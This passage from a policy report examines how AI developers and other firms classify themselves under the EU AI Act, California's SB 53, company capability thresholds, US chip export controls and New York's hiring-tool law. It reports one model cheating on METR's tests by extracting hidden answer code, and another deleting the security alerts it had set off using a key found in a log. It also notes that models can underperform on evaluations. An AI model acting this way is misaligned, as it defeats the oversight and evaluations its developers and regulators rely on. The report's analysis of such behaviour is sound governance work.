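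The main support for Andrš's conclusion is recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the act's articles. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would be unnecessary if internal use never counted. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) combines these sentences, so that internal use is exempt only if the model also has no systemic risk.

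A model can also fall under the act through the software around it. The act applies to AI systems that a provider "puts into service", including for its own use in the EU. If a company builds its model into a coding tool for its engineers in Dublin, it has arguably put a system into service, and the model inside then counts as placed on the market under recital 97.

The contrary reading relies on the wording of the articles. Apollo Research notes in a memorandum on internal deployment that Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" for AI systems but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. The drafters used both phrases in one provision, so they presumably meant different things by them, and a company that gives a model only to its own engineers has not supplied it to anyone else. The act also defines a provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the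 market, so a company that never does this can say it is not a provider. Courts can use recitals to interpret an article, but not to add a duty missing from it.

Developers can also use the research exclusions to argue that a model is out of scope. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model has its own exclusion for research and prototyping. Recital 97 limits that exclusion to models used for that "sole purpose", but the definition itself does not. If a company uses an unreleased model both for experiments and to run its payroll, it can cite the definition to claim the exclusion, and the Commission can cite the recital to reject the claim.

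The strength of these arguments depends on what the model does. If an unreleased model checks every payment for a bank's European customers, or ranks job applicants in Paris, the company's case is weak, because the 2025 guidelines expressly list internal processes that are essential to a service or affect people's rights in the EU. If the model only helps researchers in California design its successor, the company's case is at least as good as the Commission's. The guidelines don't repeat the 2024 condition about systemic risk, though the Commission tells readers to interpret its examples in line with recital 97. Pistillo treats coverage of internal deployment as an open question. A company that thinks the rules don't cover it can act on that view until the Commission challenges it, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

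It is also unclear when the duties begin. The Commission wants companies to give notice before the large pre-training run, when they may not have decided whether to release the model. A company that says it has no plan to release the model can conclude that it is not yet a provider, and outsiders cannot check whether it has such a plan. The AI Office had promised to clarify what providers must do during development, but Orrick found no significant explanation in the guidelines. Parliament and governments amended the act in July 2026, mostly to postpone duties for high-risk systems, and left its core requirements unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

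California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, whether or not it ever releases them. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and tells the state about. It can't avoid the duty by never making an assessment, because its published plan must also cover how it assesses and manages these risks.

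The developer still decides a good deal. SB 53 calls for it to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the act doesn't define this word. Forty researchers who run a model day and night may use it more extensively than 4,000 employees who ask it for help with emails, but a company could count users and conclude the opposite. The state receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. The duty also does not cover the well-funded company with revenues of $80 million, which is a frontier developer but not a large one. If that company never releases its model, it does not have to provide a release report or a summary of internal risks, and the state may first hear of the model when the company reports a critical safety incident.

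## Capability thresholds that developers define and test themselves

Training compute, revenue and release dates are proxies for legislators' main worry, that a model could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Many large developers have policies that address such abilities directly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that tests AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of which set such thresholds. The developer writes the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results, so it has more discretion than when it counts the operations used in training.

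### From a harm to a classification

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

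| Step | What someone has to choose | Who chooses at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Which dangers to track | The company, using its own criteria |
| Describe the level | How much help from a model is too much | Staff, with approval from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Choose the tests | Which tasks, and which score is a warning | Staff; the advisory group can ask for more tests |
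| Draw out the ability | Which version of the model, with which tools | Staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Score the result | What counts as a success | Staff |
| Decide | Whether the model has reached the level | The advisory group assesses; the chief executive or a delegate has the final say |

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research meet these criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. It dropped persuasion, although Google DeepMind's policy covers harmful manipulation. Requiring dangers to be measurable makes sense for a policy that relies on tests, but it also excludes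 some dangers only because they are hard to test.

The capability levels are defined in qualitative terms, so three companies could test the same model and reach different answers without any of them making a mistake. OpenAI's High level for biology requires "meaningful" help to novices in making a known biological or chemical threat. Until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly" help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. Google DeepMind asks whether a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm "at severe scale".

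Whether a model reaches a threshold depends as much on the baseline as on the adjective describing how much help the model must add. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. If a company instead compared each model with the previous year's chatbots, each might add too little help to reach the threshold, even if the total added over five years were very large.

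A developer's choice of tests can also affect how capable its model appears. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), published with a coding model, reports several tests of biological knowledge. Every model that OpenAI compared scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on a test of correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and above the median expert's 22.1 per cent on a test about problems in virology experiments. OpenAI ran both tests and treated the model as High, but a company that ran only one could have reported that its model lagged behind experts or that it beat them, depending on the test.

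Which of two models scores higher can depend on the test. On the 11 simulated network attacks that OpenAI gave to both models, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 10 and the older GPT-5.2 Thinking in seven. On network attacks designed by Irregular, a security company, the newer model averaged 86 per cent and the older one 100 per cent, though Irregular ran the two models with different software.

Testers then have to find the full extent of what the model can do. OpenAI says it tests with the strongest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It treats the result as a minimum because users may later find better methods. Models can also underperform in tests, so a low score is weaker evidence of a model's capability than a high one.

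Developers also choose how to score their tests. In OpenAI's network exercises, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds on average in one attempt out of ten would pass about 81 per cent of such scenarios, but only 10 per cent if it had a single attempt at each. This rule suits a threat in which an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has reached a biological threshold, so that refusing does not make a model appear less capable. If a model answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly and refuses another 30 per cent, its score for that purpose is 90 per cent.

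The scores inform the decision but do not determine it, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it, although the board may reverse the decision. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end the leadership's power to override the group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews a report on every covered model. This may be loose wording, but a change from required to optional review would matter.

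Google DeepMind and Anthropic also carry out most of these steps themselves. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to cause that harm. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it then assesses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas. Under Anthropic's policy, the company likewise judges whether its own model has reached a level that requires more protection.

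### Three scores for one model

METR's June 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring alone (METR, 2026). METR gives models software tasks and measures each task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from it than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard software, and had to decide how to score the attempts in which it cheated.

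Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. If the testers count cheating as failure, the success rate is 30 per cent and the time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If they count it as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If they discard the five attempts that involved cheating, the rate is 60 per cent and the horizon is still longer than 20 hours, but the estimate uses only half the attempts. METR's results for the real model varied even more with how cheating was counted.

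| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

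METR still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had a right to review the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the assessment as formal oversight.

An exact time horizon would not have settled the classification either, because OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement doesn't specify a number of hours. A model qualifies if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Under the first criterion, someone has to judge whether a time horizon of 71 hours on software work shows that a model is a superhuman scientist. The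 second is numerical, but OpenAI could confirm that a model had met it only after several months of progress at that pace.

Whether cheating should count probably depends on the danger being tested. A model that steals the answer to a programming task has not shown that it can do research, but finding an unintended way in during a hacking test is close to the ability the testers want to measure. GPT-5.3-Codex did this in one of OpenAI's network exercises, where it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. OpenAI called this realistic but unintended, fixed the fault and retested the model, which then failed. The final table records a failure, although the first attempt is arguably better evidence of what the model could do to a badly maintained network.

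### When a company's own policy binds it

California's SB 53 makes these policies a legal requirement for large frontier developers. According to the text METR quotes, each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework explaining how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act lets developers set the thresholds themselves, but failing to follow a published framework can break the law.

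The EU's code of practice requires a little more of companies that sign it. They must define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

A company's definition of severe harm can also differ from the law's. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold for severe harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would exceed the act's threshold but fall far below the framework's.

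On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, to explain how its practices fit California's act and the European code. The document states that OpenAI's older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the compute thresholds in laws. Keeping two documents is reasonable if one goes further than the law requires. It also lets OpenAI argue that California can enforce only the legal document, and that any stricter promise in the other is voluntary. SB 53 separately prohibits misleading statements about compliance, which might limit that argument.

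Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to add safeguards at an exact test score than a promise to add them when a model gives "meaningful" assistance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, already objected that the document barely discussed which tests OpenAI would use.

### Two narrow readings by OpenAI

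The *Preparedness Framework* covers any release with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Its examples include "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, but it does not define "frontier model." The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

OpenAI published this version in April 2025. The same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a separate system card, saying that none was needed because the model was not a frontier model. That is defensible if OpenAI already had stronger models with adequate safeguards, because a weaker one would add little risk. But outsiders needed test results to check the classification, and OpenAI gave the classification as its reason for not publishing a card. Under SB 53, a company could not use this reason to avoid the release report for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless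 of how the model compared with others.

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about which safeguards a classification required. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by failing to apply the safeguards its framework required for such a model. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance".

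These safeguards deal with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. In the framework's table of risks and safeguards, the safeguards column for High cyber capability requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risks column, a model with such skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's controls. Long-range autonomy is roughly the ability to carry out a whole attack without human direction.

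OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

The critics' reading is better than OpenAI's, because the requirement itself is unconditional, and the drafters could easily have repeated the condition in it. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguards in the table respond to the risks beside them. The company could also have complied under the critics' reading by showing that the model could not act alone for long, since the framework elsewhere accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one way to meet the misalignment standard.

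The dispute is therefore largely about the burden of proof. The critics read the requirement to mean that OpenAI had to show the model lacked autonomy, while OpenAI read it to apply only if the model had that autonomy. OpenAI judged this for itself, while admitting that it had no robust test. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, and on its own experts' opinion.

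The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one of Irregular's tests. But American government testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the network exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model may well have lacked the full ability the framework describes, but nobody had shown that it did.

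A state cannot introduce its own definition of a treaty term after signing. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own rule and may change it for the future, so the timing of any clarification matters. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. OpenAI instead used the document that accompanied the release to explain what the rule had meant. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

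### Classifications on the side of caution

OpenAI was much less lenient about the High label itself. It said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, but could not rule it out because the model, unlike earlier models, had passed the warning score on all three of the company's cyber tests.

The margin may have been small. OpenAI wrote that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had lacked the necessary consistency. On OpenAI's consistency benchmark, the older model scored 87 per cent and the new one 90, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. The gap was wider in the network exercises, where the new model passed 12 of 15 scenarios and the old one eight. OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued that strong results were not enough, but it chose the higher classification.

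OpenAI thus read the evidence about this model cautiously but its own obligations narrowly. The High label led to monitoring and identity checks, which OpenAI had been preparing for months, to stop customers from misusing the model. Under the critics' reading, the label would also have required protection against the model itself during internal use. OpenAI admitted that its internal monitoring, which reviewed actions only afterwards, would not have met the standard for that protection.

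A stronger case came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, its first model to receive that label for cybersecurity. OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid the label, because under its 2025 framework a Critical classification means halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

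OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August, along with new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. OpenAI thus recognised that it might have a Critical model before it finished the rules for one. In November it said it was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until that model could meet the company's safety standards.

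Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It found that the model had reached CB-1, the lower of its levels for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A finding that a model has not reached CB-2 is harder to check, because testers can compare a model's advice on a known weapon with the known steps for making it, but they have no such reference for a novel one.

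These cases suggest that developers do not always choose the lowest classification they can defend. They do not show that developers are usually cautious, because outsiders hear about the models a company places in a high category and often learn little about those it leaves out. A high rating can also help a company by signaling to customers that the model is powerful and by protecting the company from blame if something goes wrong.

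### Capability or computation

The argument for capability thresholds is that they track risk more closely than compute thresholds do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk, and that rules built on several proxies tend to drift from their purpose. A capability threshold removes the first proxy, so it covers a small distilled model that can plan a cyberattack, whatever its training compute, and does not become outdated when developers learn to train more efficiently. It can also account for capability gained from tools and long reasoning, which a count of training operations misses.

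The main weakness of capability thresholds is that developers can usually measure capability only once the model exists, and by then people can steal it or employees may already be using it. Developers can estimate compute, by contrast, in advance. Forecasts of capability from smaller models help, as in the EU's rebuttal procedure, but they can be wrong.

Capability is also much harder to measure than training compute. Two engineers who agree on which operations count will get similar totals for the same training run, but METR's testers got estimates of 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours from the same attempts by one model. A company that wants a low classification can choose a test on which its model does poorly, use weaker tools or set a strict standard for success, and defend each choice as reasonable. The factory manager with the solvents could defend leaving out both the warehouse and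 the cleaning fluid in the same way.

It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which developers must test and report, as SB 53 does, and capability to decide which safeguards a model needs. A small developer with a dangerous model would still be exempt unless a regulator could designate the developer as covered. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside the company, and to tell the authorities when a model crosses one.

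Developers could also publish their tests, warning scores and scoring rules before they see any results, which would make it harder to pick a convenient number afterwards. METR's existing standard rule gave an estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest of the three estimates, but METR declined to rely on it because the model had cheated so often. A developer bound by its own rule would have had to report the 11.3 hours, but could also have been required to publish the other two estimates.

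## What regulated parties did when they could classify themselves

Most reporting rules for frontier models are too new to show what developers do when a narrow reading would spare them a duty. Companies have had longer to respond to American controls on chip exports and New York City's law on hiring software, which also leave them to judge whether a rule applies. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems let providers decide whether their own products qualify for an exemption, but the exemption takes effect only in December 2027, so the evidence is mostly about how firms expect to use it.

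### Chips built to fit under an export limit

An American company that wants to sell a chip abroad normally classifies the chip itself by comparing its specifications with the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods that need a licence for some destinations. The company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs the controls, for an official ruling, but usually does not have to. The entries for advanced chips consist mostly of numbers, so the company has little to interpret. The Bureau can fine it even for an honest mistake.

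In October 2022 the Bureau added an entry for the chips that train large AI models, mainly to keep them from China's military. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, which the Bureau calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The A100, made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reached both limits. It performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and it exchanges 600 gigabytes per second.

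The second limit applied to link speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the processors idle. But a chip had to reach both limits to be covered, so its maker could keep all the processing performance and slow only the links. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered the H800, a similarly modified version of the more powerful H100.

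| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 19 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 (designed after the 2023 change) | About 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | Would not have been covered | Not covered |

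Nvidia acted lawfully. The Bureau had published its limits, and Nvidia said openly that the A800 met them and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed them. It made no false declaration and did not have to stretch the meaning of any term. Designing a product to meet a rule is compliance, and governments often set limits so that companies will redesign their products.

It is less clear how much the redesign served the rule's purpose. The slower links made the chips less useful for large training runs, but skilled engineers could partly compensate. DeepSeek's cost estimate for its V3 model was based on H800 hours, and its technical report describes how the engineers kept the chips calculating while data moved between them. The slower links may still have hindered DeepSeek, even though V3 was a good model.

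In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the limit on link speed. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total processing performance was 4,800 or more, however slow its links, which brought in the A800 and the H800. The Bureau also added a test of performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a performance of at least 1,600 was covered if its density was 5.92 or more. Without this test, a maker could have avoided the licence requirement by splitting one powerful design into several small chips. Five equal parts of an H100 would each have a performance of about 3,200, which is under 4,800, but they would still be covered because their density would be 19.

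The Bureau created a second band below these limits. Exporters of chips in this band could often notify the Bureau before shipping and wait to hear whether they needed a licence. The band covered chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. It left out chips that their makers had not "designed or marketed" for data centres. This exclusion is one of the few parts of the entry that depend on the maker's own account of its product.

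The performance of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was about 1 per cent below the bottom of that band. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes per second. It also added fast memory, which helps more with running a model than with training one. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. The government did not have to amend the published limits to do this, so the letter worked much like a designation under the EU's AI Act.

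American policy then became more permissive. In August 2025 the government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. In January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is below both limits. Exporters must still apply for a licence, and an independent US laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. Unlike the 2023 limits, which determined whether a company had to apply, the new limits determine how the Bureau reviews the application.

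This case is well documented because the chips are commercial products with public specifications. It shows how one prominent company responded to an exact limit, but provides little evidence of how smaller exporters classify lesser-known goods.

### Europe's exemption for listed systems

The EU's AI Act regulates software for particular uses separately from general-purpose models. An annex lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control. An AI system intended for a listed use is high-risk, and its provider has extensive duties, unless the exemption in Article 6(3) applies. The current wording, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts a system that "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example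 because it does not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions.

| The system is intended to | A hiring tool that might qualify |
|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Files applications by job number |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Tidies the wording of an assessment a recruiter has written |
| Detect patterns in decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Flags a month in which a department rejected far more applicants than usual |
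| Perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Translates CVs before a recruiter reads them |

Lawyers can argue over whether meeting one condition is enough for an exemption. A provider might say that a system for a narrow procedural task is exempt whatever its effects, and an authority might answer that the risk must also be insignificant. The wording favors the provider, since the exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". The authority has some support in the article's purpose, which is to exempt systems that do little harm.

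One exception removes much of this discretion by making a listed system high-risk whenever it performs profiling, which National Law Review describes as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects. A tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job evaluates personal aspects of each applicant, so its provider almost certainly can't use the exemption, even if the ranking is only "preparatory" to an interview. To stay outside the high-risk class, the provider would have to sell a tool that extracts qualifications from a CV and leaves the judging to someone else.

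Under Article 6(4), a provider that considers its listed system not high-risk must document its assessment before putting the system on the market. It must also register the system in an EU database and give national authorities the documentation if they ask. This is more demanding than California's SB 53 because the provider has to leave a record of its decision.

The registration duty was nearly deleted in 2026. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), a critique by a digital rights network, the final agreement on amending the act kept the duty but weakened transparency. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but removes two items from the database entry. Going by the order of the items in SpringLex (2024), a copy of the original act, these are the short summary of the provider's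 grounds and the list of member states where the system is available.

The entry still has to name the condition the provider relies on, so the public will be able to read that a recruitment tool performs a "preparatory task", but not why the provider thinks so. Leaving out a summary of a few sentences saves the provider very little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway, but a competitor or a trade union would need that summary to tell whether the claim was plausible. Without it, they will have to persuade an authority to ask for the file.

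An authority that does ask can evaluate a system that its provider called non-high-risk, reclassify it and require corrections, according to the European Commission's *Article 80*. The act specifically provides for fines if the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, as quoted in myctrl.tools' *Article 80.7*. A provider that misclassified its system in good faith could correct the mistake and would have a defence against that particular fine.

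The Commission has tried to reduce such mistakes. It published non-binding draft guidelines on classification in 2026, after missing a 2 February deadline, and took comments until 23 June. National Law Review reports that the draft requires providers to describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose, and that they cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by saying they exclude high-risk uses. If a company advertises a CV-scoring tool to recruiters, a line in its terms of service forbidding use in hiring should not keep the tool out of that class.

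The 2026 amendments also changed how manufacturers classify AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. Such AI is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of a product that needs an outside assessment. The new definition is based first on the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines, and excludes systems used only for matters such as convenience or efficiency. A provider could describe software that assigns lifts to floors as a way to shorten waiting times. But the European Union kept an objective test, under which software whose failure would endanger people still counts as a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. This would include lift software if a fault could send a lift off with its doors open.

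Nobody can yet measure how providers use the Article 6(3) exemption. The amendments postponed the rules for listed systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company can therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to private employers without having to classify it.

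Existing surveys show more uncertainty than evasion. In a study published in March 2023, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems used in companies under the draft act. It rated 18 per cent as high-risk and 42 per cent as low-risk, and could not classify the other 40 per cent. In an earlier survey of 113 European AI start-ups, about a third expected their systems to be high-risk, compared with the 5 to 15 per cent that the Commission had assumed. So before the exemption took its final form, firms did not generally assume that they were out of scope. But they could answer a survey without the expense that a high-risk classification will bring in 2028. The 40 per cent of unclear cases is the more useful figure, because a provider could choose the cheaper classification for those systems and defend it.

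### New York's hiring law and the word "substantially"

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences in its results by sex and race, publish the findings on its website, and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not limit how large the differences can be.

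The law applies only if the tool serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined the phrase narrowly. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, lists three ways an employer can fall under the definition: relying on the tool's output alone, giving the output more weight than any other single criterion, or using the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

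If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each, the law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. If the employer changes the weights to 34 per cent for the interview and 33 for each of the others, the law no longer applies, although the software, its scores and any bias in them are the same. Few employers write down such weights. A recruiter who glances at a ranking and then reads the top twenty applications may not know how much the ranking influenced her, and the employer can describe her work in whichever way suits it.

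Some employers have excluded themselves when the definition does not allow it. In NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring software, described a common argument that the law does not cover a tool unless it entirely replaces human judgement. This is wrong, because a tool can be covered if people make the final decision but give its score the most weight. An employer that relies on this argument has misread the rule, but its website looks the same as that of an employer with the 34 per cent interview, which falls just outside the definition.

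### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents in October and November 2023, as job applicants would. The researchers began with 568 employers, mostly ones that had recently hired Cornell graduates, removed those with no presence near New York and drew a random sample of 391. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

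| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs in New York City at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and only 11 had published both documents. The researchers could not calculate a compliance rate for audits because they did not know how many employers used covered tools and therefore had to publish one. The rate was about 5 per cent if all 267 used such tools, and 100 per cent if only those 14 did. The researchers call this "null compliance", a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

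The researchers list seven possible reasons why an applicant might find no audit or notice on an employer's website. The employer may not use the kind of hiring tool the law covers, may not have heard of the law, or may have concluded that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit and have decided not to publish it. It may have sent its notice to applicants by email or post, or put the documents where applicants are unlikely to look. Several of these reasons are lawful and several are not, and an applicant who finds nothing can't tell which applies.

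Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which takes it out of scope. The replies are good evidence that employers use their discretion, but not of how often they use it correctly, because employers chose whether to reply and didn't have to give reasons. The sample is also limited because employers that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that come after applying.

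The published audits were suspiciously good. As a rule of thumb, American employment lawyers consider hiring suspect if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of another's. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits were below that level. Yet auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the test. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with two ratios below four-fifths, for unknown reasons.

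An employer with a bad audit result has a motive to keep it private. A published audit can become evidence in a discrimination case, while the penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day. (The law doesn't specify whether a violation is per tool, per job or per applicant.) An employer unsure whether the law applies can decide that it doesn't, and avoid both creating that evidence and paying the penalty.

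The audit method might also explain some of the good results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from different positions and even different employers. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for each of two jobs. The software passes 30 women and 50 men for one job, and 50 women and 30 men for the other. Each job has a ratio of 0.6, which fails the test, but the merged figures are 80 out of 200 for both sexes, a ratio of 1.0. Good published ratios could therefore come from selective publication, merged data, or fair software, and the audits alone don't show how much each contributed.

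### The Comptroller's audit

Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that about 25 companies had audits in September 2024, when the city had not yet brought an enforcement action. Gerchick et al. (2025) looked for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

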